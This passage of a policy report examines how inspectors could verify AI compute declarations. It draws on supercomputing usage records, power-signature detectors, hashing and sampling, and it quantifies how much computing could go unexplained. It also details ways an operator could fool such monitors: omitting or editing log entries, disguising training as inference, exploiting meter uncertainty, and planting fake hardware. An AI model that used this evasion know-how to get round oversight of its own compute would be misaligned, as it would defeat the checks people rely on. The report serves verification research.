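| Matching names | Works for well-known programs and honest users | Would not separate training from inference |
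| Comparing files | Exact hashes fail when users rebuild programs | Exact hashes could work if the operator declared each new version |
| Measuring resource use | A classifier chooses among many known programs | A detector would test whether work resembles what the operator declared |
| Checking the purpose | Staff can ask the researcher | Inspectors could interview staff, read code or repeat the work |

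### Recording methods and formats

The basic job record would need little change. Avellar and Grunewald calculate a customer's computing by multiplying four numbers: a chip's peak operations per second, its utilization (the share of that peak it achieves), the seconds it was active and the number of chips. A scheduler's log already contains the active time and the number of chips, and the chip's specifications give its peak speed. Utilization has to come from measurements like those of tacc_stats. Without such measurements, Avellar and Grunewald would assume a default value or estimate utilization from power use.

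Suppose a job uses 512 AI chips for 24 hours. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that peak. The job performs 512 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²² operations. A declaration could list this total beside the same job ID, start time, end time and program that a supercomputing center records.

Launch logs and preloaded libraries could capture programs on an AI cluster much as they do now. But the job would work less well as a unit of accounting for AI inference, because a service that answers users' questions may run for months. XALT normally writes its full record when a program ends, which could be long after an inspector needed it. A declaration system would need interim records, like those tacc_stats provides every ten minutes. It would also need to record each change of model, since a service might load a new one without starting a new job.

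Existing records would not let an inspector repeat a training run. XALT's record might show that a job used PyTorch on 512 chips for a day, but not the training data, the random seed or the saved copies of the model. Supercomputing centers have had little reason to keep all of this, because they can count and support their users' work without reproducing it. The registry that Scher and Thiergart describe would therefore be much larger and more sensitive than any of the usage databases.

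### Who controls the recorder

Supercomputing centers can rely on their records because the staff who keep them usually have no stake in how a particular job is recorded. Under an AI agreement, the operator would run the machines, the tracking software and the database, and it might gain a lot from a false entry. It could omit a program with the same kind of filter TACC uses to skip system commands, or edit the database afterward. An inspector who received only the finished records could not detect either.

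This problem also affects methods that don't rely on the program to report its own use. tacc_stats measures a job from outside the program, but it runs on the center's computers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, likewise classify workloads with counters built into Nvidia's chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham object that such counters are on hardware the operator controls. To trust the readings, an inspector would need tamper-resistant ways to collect them, which do not yet exist.

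Alternatively, inspectors could own the measuring instruments. A current probe on a chip's power supply or a tap on a network cable can send readings to the inspectors that never pass through the operator's software. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could probably still get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. They consider whistleblowers and interviews closer to ready, although nobody knows how well these would work against a government that controls its staff.

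Physical inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to smuggle servers to China and leave non-working replicas, bearing the makers' labels and serial-number stickers, in their place for inspectors to find.

The supercomputing precedent applies more directly when a cloud company is independent of the AI developer renting its machines. Like a supercomputing center, the provider then controls the recorder and is checking someone else's work. But Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research happens at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Even an independent provider might have to obey a government that wanted to hide a project. The arrangement is therefore better suited to enforcing a country's rules on its own companies than to checking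 the country's own compliance.

### Training and inference under one name

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster is running inference but uses part of it for training. Both programs could appear in the log as Python and load the same libraries, so an inspector could not use a list of application names to tell them apart.

A short list of permitted programs would make matching easier. Supercomputing centers need long lists because their users can add new programs at any time, but an agreement could limit a data center to a few approved workloads. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international authority could certify a workload as specific as inference with one model on one type of server, and issue the code for it. Chips with suitable security features would then run only that code.

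Exact hashes would be much more useful if an operator had to declare every new build in advance, because a file with an unknown hash would then be a discrepancy in itself. At a science center, a changed hash usually means someone has rebuilt a program, so staff learn little from it. The hash would have to cover the scripts, settings and model files as well as the Python interpreter, because those determine what the interpreter does. The inspector would also need assurance that the chips ran the same file the operator hashed.

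The work needed to keep a list of declared software current would depend on what the data center does. A site that serves a few finished models might update its software on a schedule. At a research site, engineers might try many new programs every day, and the list would soon include many custom programs that each account for little use, as happens at supercomputing centers.

Several recent studies try to distinguish training from inference using physical measurements instead of names, which none of the supercomputing studies did. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models not in its training data.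 Testing on unseen models was harder than the usual closed-set test, although every recording still belonged to one of three known categories.

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, reported that nobody had systematically tested whether training can be detected when operators try to disguise it. Two teams have since done so, one made up of Gargiulo and Kulp and the other of Rahman and Tajdari. Detection stayed high against most of the disguises but dropped sharply against some that the classifiers had not been trained to recognize.

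Classifiers can also flag innocent work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested three detection rules on simulated power readings, including readings from five workloads that were not training but had a similar rhythm of computing and pauses. Every rule labeled all five as training in at least 97% of cases. An operator could cite such results to dispute an accusation based only on power readings.

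Scher and Thiergart describe another way to support a declaration of inference, which is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that large training runs become impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while inference mainly needs text to go in and out. In their example, with groups of 128 H100 chips and a model of 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needed about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction between groups, and inference needed about 85 kilobytes a second. Newer training methods that communicate less might need only 13 megabytes a second, which is still about 150 times the figure for inference. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. The limits would also hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as inference on video.

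### Can signatures identify approved work?

Scher and Thiergart rate their signature method as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than two years to develop. They are unsure how stable signatures would be over time, but are encouraged by three earlier studies that effectively classified computer activity from high-level measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that all three studied high-performance computing systems and assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything.

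In the Stampede study, Gallo and colleagues' classifier did well on 20 known applications but could place only about a fifth or fewer of the jobs that XDMoD had been unable to name. The researchers counted an unmatched job as a failure because they wanted to know what it was. An inspector with a complete list of approved workloads would want undeclared work to match nothing, and by that standard the classifier would have flagged about four-fifths or more of the unnamed jobs. It might have missed some of the rest, although a few of those may have been known applications under other names.

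The same classifier would also have raised too many false alarms. At its stricter setting, it may have rejected nearly 15% of the known jobs. At that rate, inspectors checking 100,000 honestly declared jobs would have to investigate 15,000 of them. A fixed inference service should vary less than the work of thousands of scientists, so its rejection rate might be much lower. But an operator hiding a training run would try to make it resemble an approved program, which none of Stampede's users was trying to do.

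### Requiring an explanation for everything

Defenders of workload declarations can reply that an AI agreement could forbid unexplained work, which no science center does. Uncategorized jobs are normal at a center where researchers write their own programs. An agreement could require the operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared work would be a discrepancy, whatever the program was. Inspectors would need to recognize only the declared work, rather than every possible kind of training.

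Kimpson tested this idea on one H200 chip, using 23.4 hours of readings from a current probe. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference: prefill, in which a model processes its input, and decoding, in which it generates a reply. A detector was fitted only to readings from this work, with no examples of training, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second segments that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

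The result depended on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. Including some training in the recordings was a more serious problem, because the detector could then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training jobs to confirm that the detector still works. Even a detector that passes this test may miss better-hidden training.

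The experiment also used only one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none of the disguises was adapted to this detector. A company that served many models would have to record every one of them under different loads, and recordings from a single session may not be enough. In a smaller, exploratory test, a detector based on a few minutes of one day's decoding flagged 29% of the decoding from other days.

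False alarms that are rare on one chip could overwhelm inspectors at a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with such detectors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors could also reduce their workload by ignoring alarms that did not appear on many chips at once. Still, a rule against unexplained work is practical only if honest discrepancies are few enough to investigate.

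An alarm would not prove a violation. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and its score could not distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause. Similarly, the Swiss staff who found that many jobs on Tödi could not have used its GPUs had grounds for a question but no proof of misuse. An AI agreement, however, could oblige the operator to answer and, under a rule like the one in *Article VII*, to switch off its chips if the inspectors were still not satisfied.

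### How much computing can stay unexplained

At a large data center, even a small unexplained share can be a lot of computing. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a real site. Suppose a data center has 100,000 accelerators (AI chips). Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, and they run at 40% of that peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Together they perform:

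100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The table compares that estimate with different unexplained shares, including those from two sets of supercomputing records:

| Unexplained share of the computing | Operations | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
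| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | about one-sixth |
| 6.4% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | the same |
| 8.8%, as on Blue Waters | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times |
| 61%, as on NSF's machines from 2011 to 2017 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 times |

The last two rows combine jobs that had no record of their program with jobs whose program XDMoD did not recognize. Blue Waters had some of the most complete records in supercomputing, yet if the same share of this data center's computing went unidentified, it would be enough to train GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because the Blue Waters figure is a share of node-hours and a hidden training run might use the chips more intensively than average.

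The share of unaccounted-for computing that inspectors could tolerate depends on what the agreement prohibits. The operator would need about 32% of the site's computing over the 90 days to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former US reporting rule. A lower limit would leave much less room for error. Scher and Thiergart expect dangerous models to require less computing as training methods improve, so a gap that is acceptable today might be too large in a few years.

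Small amounts of unexplained computing can also add up. One percent of this data center is 1,000 accelerators. If they all trained the same hidden model for about 19 months, they would perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required. Seven such data centers, each with 1% of its computing unexplained, could do it in 90 days if they could coordinate the training. Inspectors would therefore have to add up unexplained computing across sites and years instead of judging each report separately.

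Declared jobs can contain unexplained computing too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an inspector attributes the difference to repeated calculations without checking, the operator could use part of it for something else.

A power meter reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

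With much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, inspectors could reduce the figure to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the illustrative data center, whose full capacity is about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, it would still leave 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice GPT-4's total. This assumes that all the declared work took place, which inspectors would have to confirm separately.

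### Hashes, summaries and code

Supercomputing centers and analysts already mask some program names before they publish usage data. Secrecy would matter more under an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard its AI code and models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

The less an operator reveals, the less an inspector can check:

| What the operator provides | What an inspector could check | Main risk to secrets |
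|---|---|---|
| Total computing by workload type | Whether the totals fit the number of chips and hours | Shows the scale of each activity |
| Hashes of programs, data and models | Whether the operator later produces the same files | Shows when the same file runs again |
| Supervised recordings of declared work | Whether later work resembles it | Requires temporary access to code |
| A repeat run in a trusted data center | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | The trusted site could leak code or models |
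| Full access to code | What the program is written to do | Exposes the operator's methods |

A summary by workload type is the easiest declaration to accept, but it is also the easiest to falsify, because an operator can label 5% of its training as inference without changing the total.

A hash prevents the operator from changing a declaration later, but it does not make the declaration true. Suppose the operator hands over the hash of a training program on March 1. If an inspector asks to see the program in June, the operator has to produce the original file, because a rewritten one would have a different hash. Until then, the inspector learns almost nothing about the program's contents, unless it is on a public list of approved software. In that case, anyone with the list can compute the same hash and identify the program. The operator could prevent this by adding a secret random value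 to the file before hashing it, but inspectors could then no longer compare the hash with the list.

Fuzzy hashes like SIREN's would be riskier, because a rival could use them to learn that two secret programs were closely related.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a related idea to a whole cluster. It proposes monitoring the link between the cluster and the outside world and fingerprinting everything that passes through. Inspectors could later check whether a declared workload fits this traffic. Someone would still have to examine the workload to determine whether it is allowed.

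Inspectors could limit disclosure by examining only a random sample of the declared jobs. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are false, and a close examination always exposes a false declaration. Inspectors who examined 100 jobs would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and those who examined 300 would have about a 97% chance. But if the operator had put all its hidden training into one large job, a sample of 100 would include that job only 10% of the time. Inspectors would do better to make each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. Sampling also can't find a job that the operator never declared.

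Repeating the sampled work in a trusted data center could, in principle, give the inspector only a yes or no answer. Both countries would first have to agree that the site was secure, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. Measurements also carry some risk. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite experiments in which researchers worked out an AI model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions.

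Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read an operator's code now, without new technology. A country that refused such access would have to accept weaker checks until there was hardware that both sides trusted. They expect even the quicker versions of that hardware to take about two years to develop.
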